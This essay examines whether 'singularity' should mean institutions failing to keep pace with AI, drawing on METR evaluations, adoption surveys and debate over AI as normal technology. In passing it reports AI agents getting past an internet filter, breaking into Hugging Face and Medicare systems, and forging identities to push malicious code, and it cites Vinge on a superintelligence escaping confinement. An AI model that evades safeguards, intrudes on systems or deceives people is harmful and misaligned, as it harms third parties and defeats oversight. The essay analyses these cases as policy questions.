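Evaluators have had trouble keeping up even with the length of tasks that AI models can complete. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR had too few long tasks. It enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). To estimate a horizon, evaluators need tasks that the AI fails as well as tasks it completes. If it completes almost everything, they have to extend the fitted curve beyond the data to guess where success would fall to half. Long tasks are expensive to add because METR usually has to pay skilled people to do each one. Evaluating a model also takes at least a week or two,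 and METR listed three recent models, including GPT-5.5, that had no measurement.

In November, about six months after the notice, METR updated its tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. At a doubling time of four months, horizons would have roughly tripled in between. Even after this update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

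The new tests revealed a weakness that the old ones couldn't. According to Newsroom America, models were worse at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that AI can already direct its own research, but it puts evaluators at a disadvantage, because a company can use AI to speed up its coding while evaluators still have to invent the tests themselves.

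Finding out what a system has already done can take months too. In the Australian Medicare case, the access to the country's public health insurance system took place in June 2026, OpenAI discovered it in August, and the Australian government received notice in September. The government couldn't have responded before OpenAI discovered the access, however fast its procedures were. Better monitoring would have helped shorten the delay before discovery, but reporting deadlines like those in California and New York wouldn't have, since the fifteen days or 72 hours begin only once the developer knows that something has happened.

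### Pauses and outside evaluators

AI companies are institutions too, and have sometimes stopped work after finding a problem. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models.

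The company acted within five days in September, but took about two months to learn of the problem in the Medicare case. Its monitoring may have improved, or the later episode may have been easier to spot. Either way, OpenAI chose when to stop and on what conditions to resume. Zvi's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models of mid-November, less than two months after the wider pause. A pause of that length may be enough to repair a filter, but a legislature needs far longer to write a law.

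Outside evaluators could give the public a more independent view. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They had access to internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the researchers found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

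Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, and had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the details might show other companies how to go faster.

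His argument is reasonable, but it only justifies keeping the details from competitors. A public regulator could examine them in confidence, as bank examiners do with a bank's loans. Examiners also have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, while METR needs Anthropic's permission. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the assessment's co-authors a job during the project. The researcher declined, and METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw.

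Outside evaluators are nevertheless gaining more access to AI companies. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, and Zvi says in *AI #197* that OpenAI is also allowing some form of embedded evaluator. People who work inside a company every day may notice problems that would take a visiting team weeks to find. But they can't force the company to act on what they find, and the public will learn only as much as the company allows.

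### How quickly organisations adopt AI

Estimates of how fast AI is spreading vary with the source and with what counts as using it. The Oman Observer cites Stanford's finding that the share of organisations using generative AI in at least one part of their business rose from 33% to 71% in a year. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, however, nearly two-thirds of organisations hadn't begun to extend AI across the whole enterprise, and only 39% reported any effect on earnings. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of all firms reporting any effect on earnings was 37%, so it hadn't yet risen.

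US Census Bureau figures are much lower, probably because they include many small businesses. They show the share of American firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. At four points every eight months, adoption would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. If task length doubled every four months, it would have quadrupled in the same eight months.

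These figures could be evidence that institutions are falling behind, but the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor interpret slow adoption almost the opposite way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they separate inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them, each of which happens at its own speed. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to trail decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators limit its pace. If they are right, slow institutions hold back the effects of AI and give people time to adjust.

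Narayanan uses programming as an example of how AI spreads in stages, in slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is a product made from it. People adopt the editor when they use it to write simple apps for themselves. In the last stage, they might change their habits so much that everyone has highly personalised software. A better model doesn't automatically bring that stage closer, since people still have to build good products and learn to use them.

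Adoption may be slow partly because AI is less useful than tests suggest, and not only because institutions are slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March its agents could complete 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they could complete 46%. That is fast progress, but by May METR's tests had put the best models' 50% horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, at 16 hours or more. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research task an AI can do, and that the discrepancy is growing.

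METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and a new employee could do similar tasks without knowing the organisation. People who have been in a job for years rely on much that nobody has written down.

How long slow adoption lasts depends on its cause. A firm that holds back because AI makes too many mistakes might change its mind within months if a better model appears, but one that needs three years to reorganise will still need that time. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits therefore offer lasting protection only to the extent that institutions themselves cause the delay.

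Some effects may also arrive before organisations have changed much. Stanford's 2026 figures, cited by the Oman Observer, show that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024 in the areas most exposed to AI. Firms can stop hiring junior staff long before they redesign everyone else's work. But other things also affect hiring, so the figure alone doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused.

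### Systems that act before anyone adopts them

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best where someone has to approve an AI before it can have an effect, as a hospital does with a diagnostic program. AI research has no comparable approval step. A laboratory can use a new model the day it is created, and the products its rivals and regulators see may be months behind what its own staff use. METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from models the company hadn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026.

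OpenAI's researchers have adopted coding agents just as quickly. The median researcher's daily use reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in one month. But better tools don't guarantee proportionately faster progress. Mother Jones notes that on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this and reply that research still has to reach the rest of the world through products. A drug designed by AI still needs trials, for example, however quickly it was designed. That reply is less convincing for agents that can act online, because they can affect organizations that never adopted them, as when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios describes another case, in which an Anthropic agent in a cyber evaluation created fake identities and tried to persuade a real software developer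 to approve malicious code. Even if the developer's employer had excellent rules about its own use of AI, they would not have applied to that agent.

The episode with the fake identities caused no known harm, and people had set up both evaluations. These cases show that an AI can affect organisations that haven't chosen to use it, but not that it can do so on a scale that would overwhelm a country's institutions. Ordinary security measures might stop many such attacks, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI needs no radically new form of control.

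*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It also argues that defenders mustn't slow down while attackers speed up. But defence usually has to go through institutions. Someone must test a repair to a computer system, approve it and install it without interrupting the system. In November, Zvi described a rise in incidents where AI traffic had overloaded a system, or where the rush to repair a weakness had crashed one.

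In early December, the US government and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi connects this push with AI's growing ability to break codes, though he says the situation is still unclear. If he is right, a bank that has never used AI may have to replace the encryption in all its systems. Slow procedures would have protected that bank from a faulty AI product, but here they would keep it on the old encryption longer.

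## Should "singularity" mean that institutions can no longer keep up?

AI has outpaced some institutions at some tasks, while elsewhere slow institutions have held AI back. Neither fact shows whether "singularity" is a good name for the point where institutions can no longer cope. People can choose what a word means, but some definitions confuse readers more than others, and some imply conclusions that few people would accept. Few people have argued about this definition directly, so anyone weighing it must reconstruct much of the case on both sides.

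### Reasons to adopt the institutional usage

A supporter of the institutional usage could defend it on historical grounds, though nobody seems to have done so. The first recorded use of the word, in Ulam's account of a conversation with von Neumann, is about technology and the way people live, not superhuman machines. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also interprets that passage as linking a technological break to a social one.

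But Ulam doesn't mention institutions either, and his phrase "ever accelerating progress" fits the acceleration usage at least as well. Even if the institutional usage matched his meaning perfectly, nobody would have to follow him, just as nobody has to use "computer" in its older sense of a person who does calculations. The history shows that the institutional usage legitimately derives from the original, but not that it is the best one.

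A better argument is that people can test for an institutional singularity without agreeing on what AGI is. Alzaidi comes close to this in the Oman Observer when he says that whether the singularity has "formally arrived" matters less than whether the assumptions behind modern institutions would survive it. For example, an auditor could check whether a court decides its cases on time without deciding whether the software that lawyers use is intelligent.

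"Keeping up" is as vague as "general intelligence" until someone says what counts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, compares the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of people's capacity to control them. It notes that the comparison makes sense only in a specified context and on common scales, and it offers no calibrated measure of how effective institutions are. Still, people can settle a disagreement about whether a particular court is keeping up by counting cases, while they may go on disagreeing about AGI even after seeing every test result. This advantage applies only to claims about a named institution, not to the claim that "institutions" in general are failing.

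Alzaidi argues that his definition directs attention to things governments can change. He wants them to review who holds authority, how evidence reaches decision-makers, how often they revise their strategy and how quickly they can update regulations. A minister can act on these more easily than on the news that a machine has become more intelligent than people, for example by shortening a consultation.

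This is a good reason to study slow institutions, but not to define the singularity by them. A doctor can tell patients to exercise without defining illness as a lack of exercise. Alzaidi also says that more adaptive institutions will gain "even under a gradual AI scenario". If so, his advice is sound whether or not there is ever a singularity.

A supporter could add that the institutional usage covers rapid change from any cause. Suppose cheap laboratory equipment let thousands of small firms create new microbes, and the number of applications to release them doubled every year. The regulator might be overwhelmed without any AI involved. Neither Vinge's definition nor the AGI usage would cover this case.

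However, the acceleration usage already covers it, and the institutional usage also includes cases that have little to do with technology. If a government dismisses half its patent examiners, applications will pile up even though inventors are working no faster than before. Few people would call this a singularity, but it fits the institutional usage because technology would be changing faster than the patent office could respond.

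### Must a singularity involve superhuman minds?

Vinge would have rejected the institutional usage, since he considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Eden (2016) reached a similar view in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, concluding that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by mid-century share the features of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. By that standard, a failure of courts or parliaments would not be a singularity unless superintelligence had also appeared.

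*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) is less strict about what the word can mean. It treats definitions that emphasise technology and its effect on human biology as similar in spirit, and contrasts them with definitions that focus on economics or sociology. The institutional usage would presumably belong with the sociological definitions, making it a different kind of definition of the same word.

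Eden's three features don't fit his own sources very well. He calls Ulam's sentence von Neumann's "canonical definition", but it mentions only acceleration and a break in human affairs. If every singularity needs a superintelligence, the canonical definition doesn't describe a singularity. Eden could fairly reply that he was summarising later and more careful writers, but then his conclusion only describes how a group of specialists used the word before 2016 and doesn't show that other uses are mistakes.

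The objection still matters in practice because most readers associate the word "singularity" with superhuman machines. A newspaper that used it to describe a licensing office three years behind in its work would mislead nearly all of them.

### Does lag ever reach a breaking point?

Institutions have always lagged behind technology, so it is hard to see that lag as a singularity, which should be a turning point. Ogburn described the lag in 1922 and Toffler in 1970. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) quotes Donella Meadows and colleagues, who wrote the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, as warning that "while technology can change rapidly, political and social institutions generally change very slowly." A reader commenting on an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly made the point in mathematical terms, writing that on a smooth curve of progress "no point on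 the curve is special as a rate." But the reader added that the rules by which people coordinate can shift suddenly even while what drives them changes smoothly.

Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023) explain how this can happen in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*. A familiar kind of tipping point occurs when outside conditions cross a level beyond which a system's old state no longer exists. In a rate-induced transition, the old state remains possible at every level, and the system would stay in it if conditions changed slowly enough. If they change faster than a critical speed, the system can't adjust in time and ends up in a different state.

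Vasconcelos and colleagues give forests as one example. If droughts had intensified over several centuries, drought-resistant trees could probably have spread and replaced the others. Because they have intensified within decades, the existing trees die before the tougher species can arrive. Vasconcelos and colleagues admit that nobody has explicitly tested forests for rate-induced transitions. They think societies might undergo such transitions too, if problems grow faster than people can produce and carry out solutions.

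An imaginary agency shows how an institution could have a critical speed. Suppose technology advances by a certain number of steps a year, and the agency has to write rules for each step. When it falls behind, complaints and extra money make it work faster. If it falls too far behind, its staff no longer understand the products and work more slowly. Suppose the agency writes rules for L × (4 − L) steps a year when it is L steps behind, and for none once it is four or more behind.

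| Steps behind | Steps completed per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 |

If technology advances by three steps a year, the agency settles at one step behind; at 3.75 steps a year, it settles at one and a half steps behind. A critic could say that such lags are normal and don't mark a point where institutions can no longer keep up. But the agency can never complete more than four steps a year. If technology advances by 4.1 steps a year, an agency that starts fully up to date will be four steps behind after about nine years and will have stopped producing rules.

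The doomed agency's staff might not notice the problem for a long time. After its first year, the agency is about 1.4 steps behind, slightly less than the 1.5 steps where the surviving agency settles. Bostrom made a similar point about the singularity in a remark quoted by The Week. Someone who falls past a black hole's event horizon can never return, he said, yet to them "everything still seems the same as before."

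This example counters the claim that lag can never reach a breaking point. It doesn't show that any real agency has one, because it assumes the agency's output rises and then falls, and testing that assumption on a real regulator would take years of data. If output levelled off at four steps a year instead of falling, the agency would still have a critical speed, but it could always recover once technology slowed.

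### A singularity that depends on who is coping

Someone could also object that a singularity should affect humanity as a whole, whereas lag affects particular institutions. Meadows and colleagues observed that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops after the Second World War, improved life in some regions and did clear social harm in others. They attributed the difference to each region's existing institutions. If technology outran institutions in one district but not in the next, it seems odd to call that a turning point in history.

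A flood also depends on two things, the height of the river and the height of the bank. Engineers can save one town by raising its bank, while the town downstream may still be under water. Floods are real even though they are local, and people say where they happen. "The singularity" suggests a single event for everyone, so a supporter of the institutional usage would have to speak of "a singularity" and say which institutions it affects.

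Governments can also reverse institutional lag, whereas writers usually treat the singularity as permanent. *Is This the Singularity?* asks whether we have reached a "point of no return", and Kurzweil wrote of an irreversible transformation. If "singularity" meant a lag that a legislature could end by hiring more staff, the word would lose most of what made it alarming.

The imaginary agency suggests a partial answer, because it can lose the ability to recover. Suppose technology normally advances by three steps a year, but a sudden surge leaves the agency 3.5 steps behind. It now completes only 1.75 steps a year, so it keeps falling behind even after technology returns to its usual speed. A three-month halt in technology would bring it back within three steps, and it could then catch up on its own. But once it was four steps behind, it could not recover however long technology paused. A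 supporter could reserve "singularity" for this last condition. However, nobody could be sure an institution had reached it until a pause or a reform had failed, so the term would give governments little warning.

### Does it distract from the machines?

Alzaidi says that the deeper danger "is not that machines become smarter than people" but that institutions stay slower than the environments they have to govern. People who fear that superintelligent AI could escape human control and disempower humanity would rank those two dangers in the opposite order, so they have reason to dislike the institutional usage of "singularity".

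Faster administration wouldn't remove the danger if nobody knew how to control such a machine. Vinge thought that confining one was impractical even in principle. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, such a prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to free them. A supervisory board that met daily instead of monthly would still be like the slow masters.

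The best reply is that people can worry about both AI takeover and institutions failing to keep up, and that the second problem affects the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI takeover first among challenges that also include concentrated power, new weapons and damage to the ways people find out what is true. A takeover is also partly a problem for institutions, since someone has to decide whether a company may train a system it might not be able to control, and that decision could come too late.

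The reply is right about the two problems but doesn't justify the definition. If people need to think about both, it helps to give each its own name. Under the institutional definition, a government could truthfully announce that it had avoided the singularity because all its agencies had met their deadlines, even while engineers in the same country were losing control of a machine.

### Can technology outrun the people who decide whether to use it?

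Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology leads to the opposite objection, that an institutional singularity can hardly happen. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that individuals, firms and governments have many opportunities to intervene, because AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it rather than when they develop it.

Deployment of generative AI still had far to go, according to slides by Narayanan. About 40% of American adults were using it, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan also notes that some technologies can spread only after laws and institutions change. In such cases technology can't outrun the law, just as a hospital can't use a diagnostic program before approving it.

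This works only where an institution stands between the technology and its effects, and none did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even an institution with the power to refuse may not use it. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise lists incentives for rapid deployment among the reasons institutions may struggle.

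Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland, who compared technology to an open door that people must still decide to walk through. The comparison is a useful reminder that inventions do not determine how they are used, but it is less reassuring when one person's decision binds another. If one bank lets AI agents trade on its behalf, its competitors may feel they have to follow, and a bank that refuses can still lose money when the others' agents cause a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore holds only for some tasks, which is another reason to distrust general statements about institutions.

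### Do we need another name for lag?

English already has terms for institutions failing to keep up with change, including "cultural lag" and "the pacing problem". In *Watching our Systems Unravel*, the futurist Thomas Frey (2026) calls the same problem the "velocity gap". A critic could reasonably ask whether "singularity" does more than make the problem sound dramatic.

A supporter could answer that those terms describe a gap, whereas "singularity" would describe the moment the gap becomes unmanageable. The imaginary agency lagged at every speed of technology but broke down only when technology advanced by more than four steps a year. A word for that point would be useful, but "breakdown" and "overload" are available, and readers don't associate either with superhuman machines.

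Even an argument made in plain terms can rest on a careless comparison. Frey writes that AI can rewrite a codebase or diagnose a rare disease in the time it takes a government committee to schedule its first meeting. This compares technical tasks with a political one. A committee is slow partly because it has to find a time when people who disagree can all attend, and we can't work out how long that should take from how fast AI can code.

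### Three test cases

A good definition should classify well-understood cases sensibly, and one such case is the United States in 1970, when Toffler published *Future Shock* and many Americans felt that change was out of control. The law was certainly late. Scientists had traced the smog in Los Angeles largely to car exhaust in the early 1950s, but Congress did not pass strict national limits until the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Act required carmakers to cut the main pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years. They missed the deadline, but they soon fitted most new cars with catalytic converters, and emissions per car fell substantially.

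For the second case, imagine that a superintelligence arrives after courts, schools and regulators have spent years rehearsing for it. Its makers tested it thoroughly, and it does what people ask. The institutions adjust each time it produces something new.

In the third case, AI becomes good enough to do much of the work of accountants and junior lawyers, and then stops improving. Legislators take another eight years to decide who is liable for its mistakes.

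| Usage | United States in 1970 | Superintelligence among prepared institutions | AI stops improving, law still late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | No | Yes, if progress becomes extremely fast | No |
| Horizon | No | Yes, if nobody can foresee what it will do | No |
| AGI | No | Yes | Only if it had already matched people generally |
| Institutional | Yes, if late laws are enough | No | Yes at first |

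If strained laws and disoriented people are enough for a singularity, it had already arrived when Toffler described future shock in 1970, which seems wrong. Jefferson Public Radio runs into this problem by using his description as evidence that the singularity is already here. The station answers that AI is different because the Industrial Revolution took generations and gave people time to adapt. That may be true, but it means that the strain proves little without a figure for how fast is too fast.

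Defining the singularity as a horizon beyond which people can't predict the future can also give the wrong answer about 1970, because under Sandberg's broad wording there is always a horizon somewhere ahead. Under a narrower definition, 1970 was not a singularity. That seems right, because people then could describe the next ten years well enough to plan roads, schools and pensions.

The second case is the strongest objection to the institutional definition. A mind far beyond any human's has appeared and may be making a century's discoveries in a few years, yet by this definition no singularity has happened, because institutions have kept up. Vinge would have disagreed. He thought the new era would be essentially strange, "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be," even in the happiest version he could imagine, in which humans became their own successors and treated those who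 stayed behind kindly.

A supporter might accept the verdict and say that avoiding a singularity was the purpose of all that preparation. It is also unclear how the institutions keep up. If judges and ministers let the superintelligence draft every law, check it and recommend a decision, they may meet every deadline while approving documents they can't evaluate. If people can no longer reject a recommendation for reasons of their own, their institutions have failed to keep up in the way that matters. A definition has to cover the quality of decisions as well as their speed to classify this case correctly.

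In the third case, the institutional usage could mean two different things. If the singularity means that AI is changing faster than institutions can, it ends on the day AI stops improving, although people injured by its mistakes still have no remedy. If it means that the law is out of date, it continues for eight more years while the technology stands still and legislators slowly finish an ordinary piece of work. Neither sounds like a break in history. Vinge would have said that no singularity had occurred, since this case resembles his glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs.

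The AGI usage also has a problem here. If the machine had matched people across most work before it stopped improving, that would count as a singularity even if the machine then spread slowly and the law eventually caught up. The acceleration and horizon usages handle all three cases better, but someone still has to decide how fast or unpredictable change must be to qualify.

### What a usable definition would need

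The institutional idea can still be useful despite these difficulties, but a definition has to specify a lot. The table gives an invented example in which a public office tests AI models that companies have already released.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| A named institution | A national testing office with two teams |
| A task it must perform | To report on how well each leading model can carry out cyberattacks |
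| A response time | Sixty days from the model's release |
| A threshold of failure | For a whole year, companies replace more than half of the models before the office has reported on them |
| A condition on recovery | Twice the staff and a six-month halt to releases would not bring the office back below the threshold within two years |

Naming the institution and the task puts both sides of the comparison on the same scale, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends. One can compare the number of models companies release with the number an office can test, but not usefully compare a model's intelligence with a parliament's wisdom. The definition would also need some standard for the quality of the office's work, because the office could meet every deadline by publishing one-page reports.

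Measuring response time requires a starting point. In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI discovered the access to the system months after it happened, so a government that counted from the day it was notified would have seemed to respond quickly. Counting from a model's release avoids this problem because everyone knows the date.

Any threshold will be partly arbitrary, but it can reflect the harm the task is meant to prevent. For example, a report on a model the company has already withdrawn protects hardly anyone. Robert Szczerba, the technology executive quoted by The Week, says business owners should likewise know what "evidence would show autonomy increasing faster than their controls." A firm that decides this in advance will find it harder to change the threshold when the evidence arrives.

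The recovery condition distinguishes a temporary overload from a singularity. Suppose each of the two teams needs six weeks per model, so the office can test about 17 models a year. If companies release 34 in one year, the office will end the year with a backlog of 17, and a new model will wait about a year for testing. If the government then doubles the staff, the office can test 34 models a year and clear the backlog during a six-month halt to releases. Because the office can catch up, its overload is not a singularity under this definition.

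Suppose the number of releases also doubles every year. In the year after the staff doubles and the halt ends, companies release 68 models, and the office finishes 34 behind. The government would have to double the staff every year to keep up, and would soon run out of qualified people to hire. If the testers couldn't find a faster method, the office would meet the condition, and we could reasonably say that technology had outrun it.

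To say that a whole society, and not just one office, had reached an institutional singularity, someone would have to specify which institutions must fail, or how many. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in their model that the parts of a network with few connections collapse first, because they have fewer neighbours to help them adapt. The well-connected parts last longer and collapse once the less connected ones that supported them are gone. If institutions behave like this, rural school districts and small town councils would break down before national ministries, and officials in the capital might be among the last to notice. Failure would spread over time, with no obvious date on which to declare a singularity.

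### Adopt the word, qualify it or drop it

If "singularity" simply meant that institutions can no longer keep up, officials who dismiss talk of machine minds might pay attention, because the word would describe their own offices. But everything written about the singularity since Vinge would become harder to understand, and a world with a controlled superintelligence would not count as having a singularity. The detailed definition avoids the worst misclassifications only by adding so many conditions that nobody could guess them from the word.

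Writers could instead use "institutional singularity" every time. The one extra word would make clear that superhuman machines are not the criterion. They would need to choose the qualifier carefully, though, because similar phrases already have other meanings. "Legal singularity" refers to law that has become almost perfectly predictable. Pedersen's "social singularity" is the point at which people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about machines.

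Jedlička uses the same phrase, "social singularity", for something close to the reverse of Pedersen's idea, in which society can't respond coherently. For Jedlička, it is a sudden social change that happens because people expect a technological singularity, and it becomes powerful enough to redirect the development of AI or its governance. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. People who believe that superintelligence is coming might likewise organise, elect new governments and stop it. He says explicitly that this is not merely "regulatory delay".

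Qualifying the word also doesn't help when speakers combine several meanings. In October 2026, Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He described it as progress that people struggle to keep up with, but also drew on Vinge's talk of greater-than-human intelligence and discarded models. A central banker in the audience could have concluded that research would speed up, that superhuman minds had arrived or that her forecasts were worthless, and each conclusion calls for different preparations.

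The meanings may be connected. *A World of Views* (2014) argues that as a singularity approaches, past experience becomes a poor guide and predictive models lose much of their power, while institutions keep basing their policies on such models. If that is right, the loss of foresight would be one cause of institutional failure. We need separate names for the two to investigate whether one causes the other.

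Dropping the word would remove the confusion, and Bostrom chose to do so when he wrote *Superintelligence*. It might also improve policy. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes belief in a coming singularity as a map that has influenced investment and government policy, and raises the question of what happens if the map is wrong. A legislator who thinks in terms of a singularity may look for a single date to prepare for, when her real difficulty is a dozen rules that are overdue for different reasons.

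The drawback is that other people will keep using the word, and anyone who wants to answer them has to use it too. Bostrom was still explaining it in 2026. It would therefore be sensible to qualify "singularity" when discussing someone else's claim, and to leave it out when making a new claim about institutions. A legislator could check a claim such as "the office takes longer to test a model than companies take to replace it" more easily than "we are in the singularity", and could use it to decide how many testers to hire.
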